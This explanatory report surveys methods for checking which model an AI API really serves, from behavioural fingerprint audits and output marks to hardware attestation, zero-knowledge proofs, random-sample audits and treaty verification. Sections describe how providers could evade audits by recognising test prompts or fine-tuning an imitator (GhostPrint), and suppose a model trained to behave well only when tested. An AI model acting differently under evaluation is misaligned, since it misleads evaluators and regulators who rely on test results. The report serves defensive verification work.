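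*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models by asking for obscure numerical facts. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change each time. The method therefore uses questions in between, to which one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while others answer differently. In a test of four models, each repeated its recorded answers to these questions 84 to 93% of the time, and the other models gave those answers 44 to 79% of the time.

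The auditor first records a trusted endpoint's answers and measures how often that endpoint disagrees with itself. The auditor then asks the suspect endpoint the same questions and flags it if its answers differ from the recorded ones too often to be explained by chance. In tests on 16 commercial models, this method caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials or in 28 more on an expanded set of models, but with only 44 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67.

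When only some replies came from a substitute model, the method needed that share to be 15 to 34% to catch cheap substitutes 95% of the time, and 22 to 55% to catch substitutes of the same class as often. The method is designed to tolerate differences between serving systems, so it is poorly suited to detecting quantisation.

Fang and colleagues then audited resellers. On six platforms, they flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. Answers from one platform's "Claude Sonnet 4.6" differed from the recorded answers 43.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the trusted endpoint. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version on one.

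The same researchers tried rival methods under six deployment settings, with different system prompts and temperatures. The equality test flagged the honest endpoint in 29 of 30 trials, and IRIS flagged it in 6 of 30. This seems to contradict Mei and colleagues, who found that the equality test flagged almost nothing. The difference probably comes from calibration. A test set up for one configuration wrongly flags honest providers that use another, but it loses statistical power when the auditor widens it to allow for many configurations. Both groups were also comparing their own method with rivals.

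### The August 2026 study of DeepSeek endpoints

In August 2026, 科技行者's *你花钱买的AI模型，真的是你以为的那个模型吗* (roughly, "Is the AI model you paid for really the one you think it is?") asked whether third parties that sell DeepSeek or Kimi K2 serve the official model. The study behind the report tested only DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) mentions Kimi K2 as an example of a model that is expensive to host, since its smallest recommended installation needs 16 GPUs.

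The researchers, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, asked each endpoint to pick a digit at random under 12 different instructions, 50 times each. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to compare the frequencies with the probabilities that DeepSeek's official API reported. The official API scored −0.0007 against itself, after a correction for chance. All six third-party services differed significantly, with scores from 0.12 at DeepInfra to 0.57 at Aliyun. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time has a divergence of 0.13 from a fair coin, and one that lands heads 97% of the time has a divergence of about 0.56.

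These differences are large, but they are weak evidence of substitution. The only endpoint in the test known to serve the genuine model was the official API, which was compared with itself, so the test doesn't show how an independent provider running the right weights on different software would have scored. DeepInfra advertised that it served an 8-bit version. The scores were also a poor guide to quality. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the official API completed 53.9% of the tasks, Aliyun 50.6% and Volcengine Ark 59.6%.

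Wu and colleagues also looked for occasional faults by scoring 20 long texts from each service. DigitalOcean had the most extreme deviations and the lowest Terminal-Bench result, 37.1%. But 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, which a slow server could cause even when running the correct model.

### When a provider can recognise the audit

All these tests depend on the provider serving the auditor in the same way as any other customer. If a provider recognises the audit prompts and uses the claimed model only for those, the audit doesn't show what other customers receive.

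A provider can greatly weaken a behavioural test even if it recognises audit prompts imperfectly. Suppose it substitutes another model for half of its ordinary replies, but recognises 90% of audit prompts and answers those with the claimed model. Only 5% of the replies the auditor sees are then substituted, and the squared discrepancy falls from 25% to 0.25% of its value under full substitution.

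Published benchmarks and fixed question sets are the easiest for a provider to recognise. Keeping the questions secret helps for a while, but Wu and colleagues point out that they can leak, or a provider can work them out from repeated audits. Asking for random digits or sending the same prompt 50 times is also unusual. The rank-based test and API-TAIL are harder to recognise because they send each ordinary-looking prompt once. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each model and can reword them as normal conversation. None of these methods is guaranteed to work against a provider that recognises every audit.

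A provider could also train a cheap model to imitate the expected answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, an attack in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprinting audits.

### The missing reference for closed models

The rank-based test and API-TAIL need the claimed model's probabilities for every token, so an outsider can use them only on open-weight models. An outsider has no trusted copy of GPT-6 Astra or Claude to run.

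The usual substitute is the developer's own API, as in the shadow-API audit, or a large cloud company's copy of the model. Fang and colleagues used both, taking their GPT-5.4 reference from OpenAI and their Claude Opus 4.6 reference from Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Such a reference can expose a reseller that swaps models. But if the developer itself serves a cheaper model under the advertised name, a reference from its own API changes too and still matches the service. An auditor can compare current answers with earlier recordings, but a difference shows only that something changed, not which version, if either, was the model the developer had described.

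Open models can have a similar problem when the auditor relies on an API instead of running the weights. If the developer has no API, *Token Arena* uses the full-precision endpoint with the highest fidelity in its catalogue as its reference and labels the result as second-tier. Any fault in that endpoint becomes part of the standard for all the others.

An auditor needs the developer's help to check a closed model at its source. Two recent proposals instead put the evidence in the model's output.

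### SUMMARK's marks in reasoning summaries

Many services hide a model's full reasoning and show a short summary beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SUMMARK, which puts a hidden statistical mark in that summary.

Before the service starts, a trusted auditor gets access to each model and uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for it. The sets for different models overlap only partly. The auditor then trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, that makes its summaries use words from its set more often. To check a summary, the auditor counts those words and compares the count with what is normal for the claimed model:

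$$Z=\frac{C-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $C$ is the count, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. If the score is too low, another model probably wrote the summary.

The tests covered four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At a 1% false alarm rate, the check caught an average of 97.5 to 100% of substituted summaries, depending on the subject, and at least 87.4% for every pair of models. It also caught most quantised versions, but detected only 3.6 to 44.5% of summaries from the 8-bit version of the smallest model. Translating summaries into another language and back reduced average detection to 79%. In the most successful forgery, a substitute trained on genuine marked summaries passed 62.9% of the time.

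SUMMARK requires a lot of cooperation from the provider, which has to let the auditor prepare every model and run the adapter for every summary, through a system that prevents the provider from accessing the adapter or key. Even then, the mark covers only the summary, so a provider could have the claimed model write a short summary and a cheaper model write the answer.

### The ellipse in the log-probabilities

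Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use a mark that occurs naturally in a model's outputs. Near the end of almost every modern language model, a normalisation step scales the activations to a fixed length, which puts them on a sphere. The final layer then stretches, rotates and shifts this sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. Each model has its own ellipse, and all its token scores lie on it.

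A verifier who knows the ellipse reverses the last step and checks whether the result has length 1. Suppose the last step of a two-dimensional model stretches a circle by 3 horizontally and 2 vertically. Dividing by 3 and 2 turns the output $(1.8,\,1.6)$ into $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1, so this model could have produced it. The output $(1.8,\,1.2)$ becomes $(0.6,\,0.6)$, and its length of about 0.85 rules the model out.

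Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models and an earlier version of one of them. Each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. A single generation step is enough, and the verifier needs neither the prompt nor the full weights.

To forge such outputs by any known method, an outsider would first have to work out the ellipse from many genuine outputs. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width of the model's last layer. The researchers did this for a tiny model with a width of 64. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, it would take about 69 billion ($64^6$) times as long.

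The provider has to return log-probabilities for thousands of possible tokens at a step, far more than the maximum of 20 returned by any API in Cai and colleagues' list. It also has to give the ellipse to a verifier who will keep it secret, because anyone who knows it can create matching outputs. Finlayson and colleagues compare this to a message authentication code, in which the same key is used to create and check the evidence.

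The provider knows the ellipse, so it could adjust a cheaper model's scores to fit it. It might not need to adjust them if it quantised only the earlier layers, since the ellipse would stay the same. The method is therefore more useful against a reseller, which doesn't have the weights. But because the check doesn't use the prompt, a reseller could still attach genuine log-probabilities from another request, unless the verifier also checked that they fitted the text.

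## When should one use attestation, behavioural tests or both?

The right method depends mainly on whom the customer suspects, whether the weights are public, and how much the provider will cooperate. The figures in this table come from tests run under very different conditions, so they are only a rough guide.

| | Signed receipts | Hardware attestation | Full proofs | Partial checks | Behavioural tests |
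|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider has to do | Sign responses and publish a key | Run the model in a TEE with inspectable code | Commit to the weights and prove responses | Disclose seeds or activations, or prove samples | Nothing |
| Whom the customer has to trust | The provider | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | Nobody, if the proof system and verifier are sound | Whoever reruns the model; nobody for sampled proofs | The source of the reference model |
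| What the evidence covers | One response | One response, if a key inside the TEE signs it | One response | One response or a batch | An endpoint during the test |
| Sensitivity to quantisation | None | Exact, if the measurement covers the weights | Exact, if the proof covers the whole reply | Good for 4-bit weights, with enough tokens | Fair for 4-bit weights, poor for 8-bit |
| Cost | Milliseconds | About 1 to 18% of throughput in most tests | About 72 times the GPU time of prefill | One prefill pass to rerun; sampled proofs about 100 times generation so far | Under $1 per audit for recent methods |
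| Use with closed weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sampled proofs only, unless an insider reruns the model | Only against the developer's own API or a trusted copy |

### A customer behind a reseller

A customer who trusts the developer and doubts only the reseller needs the least evidence. If the developer signs its responses, a valid receipt for every reply is enough.

Hardware attestation can work through a reseller too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services that encrypt the prompt so that only the attested code can read it. A reseller can forward the prompt but can't have another model answer it. Public logs keep the hardware reports, so an auditor can later compare what ran on a given day with the published source code.

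If the developer offers neither, the customer has to use behavioural tests. They suit this case fairly well, because the developer's API provides a reference and the most profitable fraud, selling a small model under the name of an expensive one, is also the easiest to detect. The customer should repeat the test at irregular times from its ordinary account. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passed their checks may later serve a different model. Four of the 17 shadow services they identified had closed by the time they wrote, so a customer who finds a substitution may be unable to complain to the service.

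### A customer who doubts the provider

If a provider signs a false model name, the receipt preserves that statement as evidence but doesn't show that it is false. The customer needs another way to find that out, and the options are much better for open models than for closed ones.

With an open model, the customer can rerun a sample of its own past responses on a trusted copy. Because the check uses ordinary traffic, the provider has no audit prompts to recognise. The provider has to disclose its seeds unless the customer works at temperature zero. CommitLLM, a protocol from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, is a more formal version for open-weight models. The provider keeps its normal GPU serving, commits to its work and answers audits later. The center presents the protocol as a middle way between statistical fingerprints, which a provider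 can fool, and zero-knowledge proofs, which need too much computation for production. If the provider won't cooperate at all, the best behavioural tests can still detect a clearly different model that produces a tenth of the replies, but probably not an 8-bit copy of the promised model.

With a closed model, behavioural tests are a poor defence against the developer, because the developer usually supplies the only reference for comparison. The remaining options are attested hardware and proofs. Attestation adds little enough overhead to cover all of a customer's traffic, and it is the better choice if a separate company houses the machines. However, it may not be available for the largest models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, describes current systems as typically unsuitable for large-scale inference on frontier models with several terabytes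 of weights.

Proofs make more sense for a few important responses. A bank that used a model to help assess loans could ask for proofs only of the answers behind decisions that applicants disputed. Song's design would also guard against two kinds of cheating that don't involve the weights. The provider commits to its hidden prompts, so it can't secretly replace one, and the customer's nonce stops it from reusing a stored answer from an earlier request.

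### A researcher who needs a reproducible result

A researcher has to convince readers who may doubt the researcher as much as the provider, possibly years later. An open model is the best choice if the research question allows it. The researcher can publish a hash of the weights along with the software version, hardware type, settings and seeds, so that anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the experiment.

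A receipt or proof can establish what produced the original data, but it can't make a result on a closed model repeatable once the provider has retired the model. As in an audit, the researcher should publish the prompts and nonces in advance and release every receipt. If the receipts also contain a weight commitment, someone whose replication fails can check whether the weights have changed.

In the shadow-API audit, Zhang and colleagues measured how harmful the models' replies were. Scores through shadow APIs ranged from about 0.23 points below the official model's to nearly twice as high. A paper that relied on such an endpoint could report an attack that fails on the real model, or describe a model as safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose where they accessed a model and, where feasible, verify it.

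Companies may want the same kind of evidence. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, quotes an example from the FlashProve announcement where a developer says a frontier cybersecurity model has checked its software library for vulnerabilities. If the developer's customers trust the company that runs the model, a signed receipt covering the request and the reply would be enough to check this claim. They would need a proof only if they thought that company, as well as the developer, might lie.

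### An evaluator who has to know that the tested model is the deployed one

Meta's 2025 announcement of its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, quoted by Willison, gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two replies they prefer. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that developers could download.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena also changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the entry consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted replies in these comparisons. LMArena then scored the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

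In Meta's defence, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Heise found no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

If LMArena had published a hash of the weights of the model behind the entry, anyone could have hashed the downloaded weights and seen that the two models differed.

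Outsiders can't hash a closed model's weights, so a commitment can show them that the weights stayed the same, but not that they are the ones that were advertised or evaluated. Suppose a provider has version A, which reliably refuses dangerous requests, and version B, which is cheaper to run and refuses less often. The provider commits to B, answers the evaluator with A and serves B to the public. Every proof a customer requests will verify, because B produced the response, and the commitment never changes, even though the published safety results describe A.

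The evaluator therefore has to tie the commitment to the model during the test:

1. The provider publishes a weight commitment $c$ and the settings it will use, such as the number format, system prompt and reasoning budget.
2. The evaluator sends each test question with a nonce. The provider signs each response, and the signed text includes $c$.
3. The provider proves each response. The evaluator checks the proofs against $c$ and reports any that are missing.
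4. The evaluator publishes the scores together with $c$ and the settings.
5. Customers and regulators check that later responses carry the same $c$, and ask for proofs of some of them.

In the example, the provider would fail at the third step because it couldn't prove that B produced A's answers. It could commit to A instead, but then it couldn't prove that A produced the responses it later served from B.

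A test is tiny compared with a service's traffic, so proving every response in the test is practical. If a test had 10,000 questions, and each question and its answer fit within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, one H100 would need about 26 hours to produce the proofs, at 223 seconds per batch of 24. The evaluator would download 188 gigabytes of proofs and could check them in about two and a half hours on a computer with 24 processor cores, with each core checking one proof at a time.

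Two years before FlashProve, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed a related method in which the developer proves a model's outputs over a whole dataset. The developer then packages the proofs into a certificate showing that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score. This suits a public benchmark, but safety evaluators usually want to keep their questions secret until the test and would send the questions themselves.

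An evaluator with access to the weights can skip the proofs. If the provider also reveals the random string used in the commitment $c$, the evaluator can recompute $c$ from the weight files and then run those same files in its own tests.

The 1,024-token limit is the main practical obstacle for everyone else. Many safety tests give a model tools and let it work on a task for a long time, which takes far more tokens. Of the two methods, only attested hardware can currently cover the whole task. The evaluator would record the measurement of the software and weights during the test and publish it in place of $c$, but would have to accept that a provider with physical access to its own machines might forge it.

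Any change to the weights, however small, produces a new commitment, so strictly speaking the old evaluation results no longer apply. A provider that served a 16-bit version on one type of chip and an 8-bit version on another would need two commitments and two evaluations. Evaluators and regulators will have to decide which changes need a full new test and which need only a short one, because cryptography can detect a change but can't show whether it affects safety.

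The deployed system may also include other models, such as classifiers that screen requests or a model that summarises the reasoning. Song excludes the output of such models from the first version of FlashProve-Next and suggests a separate commitment for each model. An evaluator who tested a model with its safeguards on would have to publish the commitments for the safeguards too, or the provider could weaken the safeguards without changing $c$.

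### What behavioural tests still catch

A proof or hardware report covers only what someone thought to commit to. A provider can validly prove that it used the wrong decoding settings if they are in the committed configuration, and the proof may not cover the settings if they were left out. In both cases the customer gets bad answers with valid evidence, and checking the answers is the quickest way to notice the problem.

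A fairly small test can be enough to reveal a large difference in performance. In the shadow-API audit, the resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash answered fewer than half as many medical questions correctly as Google's did. On 50 such questions, Google's would get about 42 right, give or take three, and the resellers' about 18. An evaluator could rerun 50 questions from the original test every week and investigate if the score dropped.

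According to Song, FlashProve-Next also can't detect when a model thinks for less time than usual under the same committed prompt, or when an external tool gives the model false information. The first version also doesn't cover sampling settings that the user chooses.

A harder problem for safety evaluators is that the committed weights might themselves behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. A provider could deliberately train a model to behave well during the evaluation and badly afterwards, and the same $c$ would apply in both cases. Proofs that rule out a switch between two models would not detect this, because the weights stay the same. The evaluator can only respond with more behavioural testing, using prompts that look like ordinary use.

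So the evaluator needs both. Cryptographic evidence establishes that the test results are about the deployed weights, and behavioural tests supply the results.

### Signing everything and proving a random sample

Proving which model produced each response would multiply a provider's computing costs, but proving it for only a few can still deter cheating if the provider doesn't know in advance which ones will be chosen.

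The provider signs every response, with $c$ in the signed text. At the end of each day it builds a Merkle tree over all the day's receipts and publishes the root. Only after that, an auditor or a public random draw selects the responses to prove. Without the signatures, a provider could wait for the selection, generate a new answer with the right model and claim that it had sent that one. If the selection came before the responses, the provider could use the right model only where it expected a check.

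If the provider substitutes a share $s$ of responses and has to prove $n$ chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

$$P=1-(1-s)^n.$$

For $s=0.01$ and $n=300$, this is $1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$.

If one response in 1,000 is selected for proof, 300 proofs correspond to 300,000 responses. A proof takes 72 times as much GPU time as serving a response, so the proofs add 7.2% to the GPU time spent on serving. At the 94-fold ratio that Anthropic measured under the heaviest load, they would add 9.4%.

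A large service would produce 300,000 responses quickly, but a customer who sends 1,000 requests a month would receive about one proof a month, so customers have to pool their results. The provider's risk of being caught depends on how many responses it substitutes, regardless of how many it serves honestly. The risk is 10% for 100 substitutions, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. If each substitution saved one cent, the provider would save $30 by taking that 95% risk. However, it could cheat one small customer for a month and would more likely than not escape detection if that customer sent only a few hundred requests.

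Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses a condition from cryptography for an adversary that wants to cheat but must avoid being caught. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection times the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. Even a 10% chance of being caught in a signed, provable lie could deter a large provider, while an anonymous reseller with nothing to lose might accept a 95% chance.

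These figures rest on several assumptions, and some of them don't hold yet.

- **The list is complete.** A provider could leave substituted responses out of the tree. Customers have to check that their receipts are in it. One who finds a receipt missing holds signed evidence of the omission.
- **A substituted response always fails.** With FlashProve's default of one checked token per response, this is false. The 8-bit model in Solberg's tests, for example, would fail on only 4.5% of selected responses. The chance of catching 1% substitution with 300 proofs would fall from 95% to about 13%. The provider has to use the setting that checks the whole reply.
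- **An honest response never fails.** If rounding prevented an honest provider from proving 1% of its responses, 300 proofs would produce at least one failure 95% of the time, exactly as with 1% substitution. Even a failure rate of 0.1% would give a false alarm in 26% of such audits.
- **The cost ratio applies to real traffic.** The 72-fold figure comes from short requests to one model, and the ratio for longer ones could be lower or higher.

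A provider can avoid honest failures by serving the integer version of the model, but this could cost more than the proofs. At the speeds Solberg measured under load, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B would need about 27% more GPU time than an ordinary 8-bit version. That estimate is based on one researcher's software and one model, and others may do better. Still, the 7% is only part of the total cost.

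If some honest failures are unavoidable, the auditor and provider should agree beforehand what happens after one. Cankaya warns that the checks lose their deterrent effect if a cheat can blame any mismatch on a malfunction, but that the arrangement soon collapses if the auditor treats every bug as cheating. Cankaya proposes a fixed procedure in which the provider discloses more and more information until both sides can tell whether the cause was error or malice.

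### Regulation and international agreements

A regulator could use the evaluator's method to enforce a list of approved models. It would approve commitments instead of names, require providers to sign every response, and choose which responses they had to prove. Razzaq reports that Anthropic lists this as a use for FlashProve. Another listed use is confirming that hardware is serving a model rather than training a new one, which could support rules on the pace of AI development.

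A national regulator may not need zero-knowledge proofs if the law lets it inspect the weights. It could require providers to log inputs and outputs, then send inspectors to rerun a random sample on the provider's premises. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions work on secure logging for this purpose and a prototype by Roy Rinberg, one of FlashProve's developers, that handles the rounding differences between honest runs.

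Rival countries would trust each other much less. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted a system for an agreement between countries such as the United States and China. One possible rule would require developers to commit to every version of a model saved during and after training. Another would let them deploy only approved models, even inside their own companies, and approval might depend on a standard set of evaluations. The draft assumes that the inspected country may be cheating with the help of all its companies, and that the inspecting country may be trying to steal the model's weights.

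Signed responses would not be enough here, because a country could run an unapproved model and sign nothing. Cankaya therefore wants devices on the data centre's network cables to record all the traffic. The other country receives only signed hashes of the records. It later chooses random samples, and the data centre's owner feeds the matching records into an isolated facility on site. The facility reruns the work and releases only a result in an agreed format. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the facility if they become practical. Cankaya does not rely on TEEs alone, since neither country is likely to trust commercial chip makers to withstand the other's government, or their own.

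Cankaya expects such a system to be politically and commercially acceptable only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Based on FlashProve's figures, proving one response in 1,000 would cost just under 10%, excluding the cost of an integer model. At 1%, a provider could prove only one response in 7,200, so collecting 300 proofs would take about 2.2 million responses.

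Even complete evidence about the model doesn't show what people use it for. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. The weights would match their commitment in every response, so inspectors would have to examine the text. Other measurements can at least reveal unreported activity. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes sensors that record a data centre's power consumption. These sensors give only a rough picture of the work but reveal fewer commercial secrets.

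None of this is ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would let the data centres restart.

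## Who signs or proves responses today, and what holds the others back?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon do not sign their models' answers in a way that outsiders can check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the four companies' documentation as of 22 May 2026, using Vertex AI for Google and Bedrock, which sells access to several companies' models, for Amazon. Some smaller companies offer more, such as Phala, which provides signed receipts, and Tinfoil, which provides hardware reports that cover the model's weights. Anthropic released FlashProve in November, but only as a research prototype.

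### What the four services return

| Service | Unsigned evidence | Signature | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model's name, token counts, list of models that ran | On the model's reasoning | Anthropic checks the signature |
| OpenAI | Response ID, token counts, stored copy of the response | None that Ansari found | The project that made the request can retrieve the stored copy |
| Google Vertex AI | Token counts, optional log of requests and responses for other companies' models | On reasoning and tool calls | Google checks the signature; the customer owns the log |
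| Amazon Bedrock | Token counts, audit log | None of its own, but Claude's reasoning signatures work there | The customer can read the log; the API checks the signatures |

Token counts are there mainly for billing, and an intermediary can rewrite the model's name.

The stored records are better evidence, but a customer can't easily show them to anyone else. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wanted to prove to a third party that OpenAI had returned a certain text. Every OpenAI response has an ID, but only an authorised program from the same project can use it to retrieve the response. If the user sent someone the ID, a screenshot or the full reply, that person would still have to trust that the user hadn't altered it. Google's optional log has a similar weakness because it is stored in the customer's own database table.

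### Signatures that only the provider can check

Anthropic and Google do use cryptographic signatures, but for a different purpose. For example, when a program asks Claude a question that requires a database lookup, Claude reasons and requests the lookup. The program runs it and sends the result back in a new request, along with Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic needs to know that the reasoning is really Claude's and that nobody has changed it.

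The signature lets Anthropic check this. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the signature field also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Programs need to return the reasoning blocks only when they use extended reasoning with tools.

Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes a similar field for Gemini. The field holds an encrypted version of the model's reasoning so that the model can resume it in a later request. Gemini 3 models check the field more strictly than earlier models. According to Ansari, Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing from the next request.

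These signatures wouldn't convince a journal or a court, because an outsider needs a public key to check them and neither company's documentation offers one for this purpose. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for Claude's reasoning in saved sessions and finding a 600-character signature with no readable text. Anthropic holds the key, so McCanna could neither decrypt the reasoning nor check it independently.

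In the example in Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, the signature is also attached only to the reasoning block, so a reseller could pass on genuine reasoning from Claude and replace the answer that follows. An outsider with an Anthropic account might try sending the reasoning block back to see whether the API accepts it. Even if that worked, it would show only that Claude had produced the reasoning, and the answer could still have been replaced.

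Google's field can accompany answer text as well as tool calls. But Google describes its contents as the model's reasoning state, not as a statement of which model wrote the answer, and only Google can read it.

### How ready is each method?

Ansari's paper, dated 10 September 2026, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they run. The four ratings are "currently deployable", "near-term" (roughly two to three years), "requires R&D" (roughly five to ten years) and "speculative". Four of the 20 directly concern which model produced a response.

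| Method | Rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signing tool calls and reasoning | Currently deployable | A form that third parties can verify |
| Attested hardware | Near-term | Access through the large providers' model APIs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires R&D | Affordable proofs for the largest models |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Any production version |

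Signing has the top rating, "currently deployable", which means only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, in this case reasoning signatures. Ansari estimates that other providers could adopt Anthropic's or Google's method if a regulator required signatures of this type within 6 to 12 months. A signature that third parties can verify would need a further specification.

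So only the provider can check the part that could be ready within a year. The missing specification would have to define what the signature covers and how outsiders get the public key. AEX and the AIDP draft already propose answers to both.

A second person independently rated seven of the 20 methods and disagreed with Ansari on two. One was signing, which the second rater placed one step lower, at "near-term". The lower rating seems more accurate for signatures that outsiders can check.

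The other ratings need some adjustment too. Attested hardware is "near-term" only for the four services in the survey, because Phala and Tinfoil already sell it. Google and Amazon also have the necessary hardware in their clouds, and Ansari attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. Ansari wrote that proofs had been demonstrated for small models. Two months later, FlashProve proved outputs of a very large one. Its proofs still take too much computation for routine use, but the estimate of five to ten years now looks pessimistic.

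Ansari also rated each method against different adversaries. None was adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Signing and attested hardware were rated "partial", and zero-knowledge proofs "inadequate". Ansari probably rated methods mostly by what companies offer today, and none of the four offers proofs. A ranking by cryptographic strength would put proofs above signing, because a sound proof, unlike a signature, stops a dishonest provider.

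### Obstacles and replies

Proving every response takes so much computation that providers have good reason not to do it, but signing takes too little for that to be a good excuse. Attested hardware slows the service only modestly, but the provider would have to move a large service onto it.

**Routing** makes it harder to protect the signing key. One person who replied in the forum thread pointed out that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers in many data centres, some of them operated by other companies. If every server held the key, thousands of people might be able to steal it. The user who started the thread answered that a separate, more closely guarded service could sign each response after the model finished. That would protect the key from theft, but not from misuse.

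Signing for a model that runs in several companies' clouds is possible. Anthropic's reasoning signatures already work across its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, according to Ansari. Public receipts would also need published keys and a way to revoke them.

Fallback between models is a smaller problem. If a safety classifier moves a request from Fable to Opus, the provider can wait until the reply is complete and then sign the list of models that ran. Anthropic's usage record already contains that list.

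**Confidentiality** matters little for a basic receipt, which can just repeat the model's name from the reply. A more detailed receipt might also cover the number format, the hidden system prompt and the reasoning budget. The provider could sign a commitment to these settings instead of revealing them, but outsiders could still see when the commitment changed. Some providers may not want that, because each change would invite questions. They could start with receipts that include only the name.

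**Liability** is a more serious concern. During Anthropic's routing error in 2025, a signing system would have issued thousands of receipts for requests sent to the wrong servers. A customer could have presented them as evidence, making the errors harder for the company to deny than with unsigned replies.

A provider can limit this risk by stating precisely what it is signing, for example that its system recorded model X as the source of the answer. It can also publish a procedure for correcting receipts after a fault. A false model name could be unlawful even on an unsigned response, and a signature would mostly make the false statement easier to prove. The European Commission (2026) notes in its guidelines on AI transparency that EU consumer law already prohibits misleading customers about the main characteristics of a service. The guidelines don't discuss model names, but a consumer who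 paid for one model and got another could readily argue that the provider had broken this rule.

**There is no agreed standard**, so each provider has to choose its own format. AEX and the AIDP draft are incompatible, and neither is an official standard. A customer that used five providers might need five verification programs, and a router would have to preserve five kinds of receipt. But a large provider could publish a format and a key without waiting for the others. Anthropic and Google each introduced their own reasoning signatures, and software developers adapted to both. A shared standard would matter more once several companies signed their answers.

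**Demand** is the hardest obstacle to assess. In the forum thread, one participant said that API customers don't normally need public verification, and that OpenAI would want to know how the feature would make money. The user suggested benchmarks, competitions, research data and audits as uses. This short exchange is very weak evidence of what the market wants.

The shadow-API audit is better evidence that signatures would benefit somebody, since readers of the papers that relied on those resellers have good reason to ask which models produced the results. But neither those readers nor the researchers who bought from a reseller are OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI would pay for the signatures while others got much of the benefit. That may explain the lack of signatures better than any technical problem.

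The user also proposed a cheaper way to test demand: a public page on OpenAI's website that shows a stored response. ChatGPT already lets people share conversations through links. The customer would choose what the page displayed and could withdraw it later, which a signature doesn't allow. Readers would have to trust OpenAI's website but wouldn't need special software. The page would disappear if OpenAI deleted the record, so it would suit a competition better than a scientific archive.

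### What EU law requires for text

A law could create the demand for signed or proven responses that has not come from customers. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as AI-generated. It has applied since 2 August 2026, or since 2 December 2026 for systems that were already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

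The EU requires providers to show that an AI made the text, but they can do this without identifying the model. The European Commission's guidelines mention cryptographic proof of origin as one permitted technique, along with watermarks, metadata and logs, but they state that providers don't have to keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed.

A code of practice gives providers a recognised way to comply. Under the code, they add digitally signed, time-stamped metadata to formats that can hold it, such as images and PDFs. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that this doesn't apply to free-form text, which can't carry metadata. An API reply, however, has room for a signature beside the text, unlike text copied into an email.

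For free-form text of more than 200 tokens, the code instead calls for a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that software can detect. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) confirms that this single layer of marking is enough. Logging generated content is optional.

Even the signed metadata in a PDF doesn't have to name a model. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, quotes the code as requiring information on "whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated". The code only encourages providers to add more about the content's origin.

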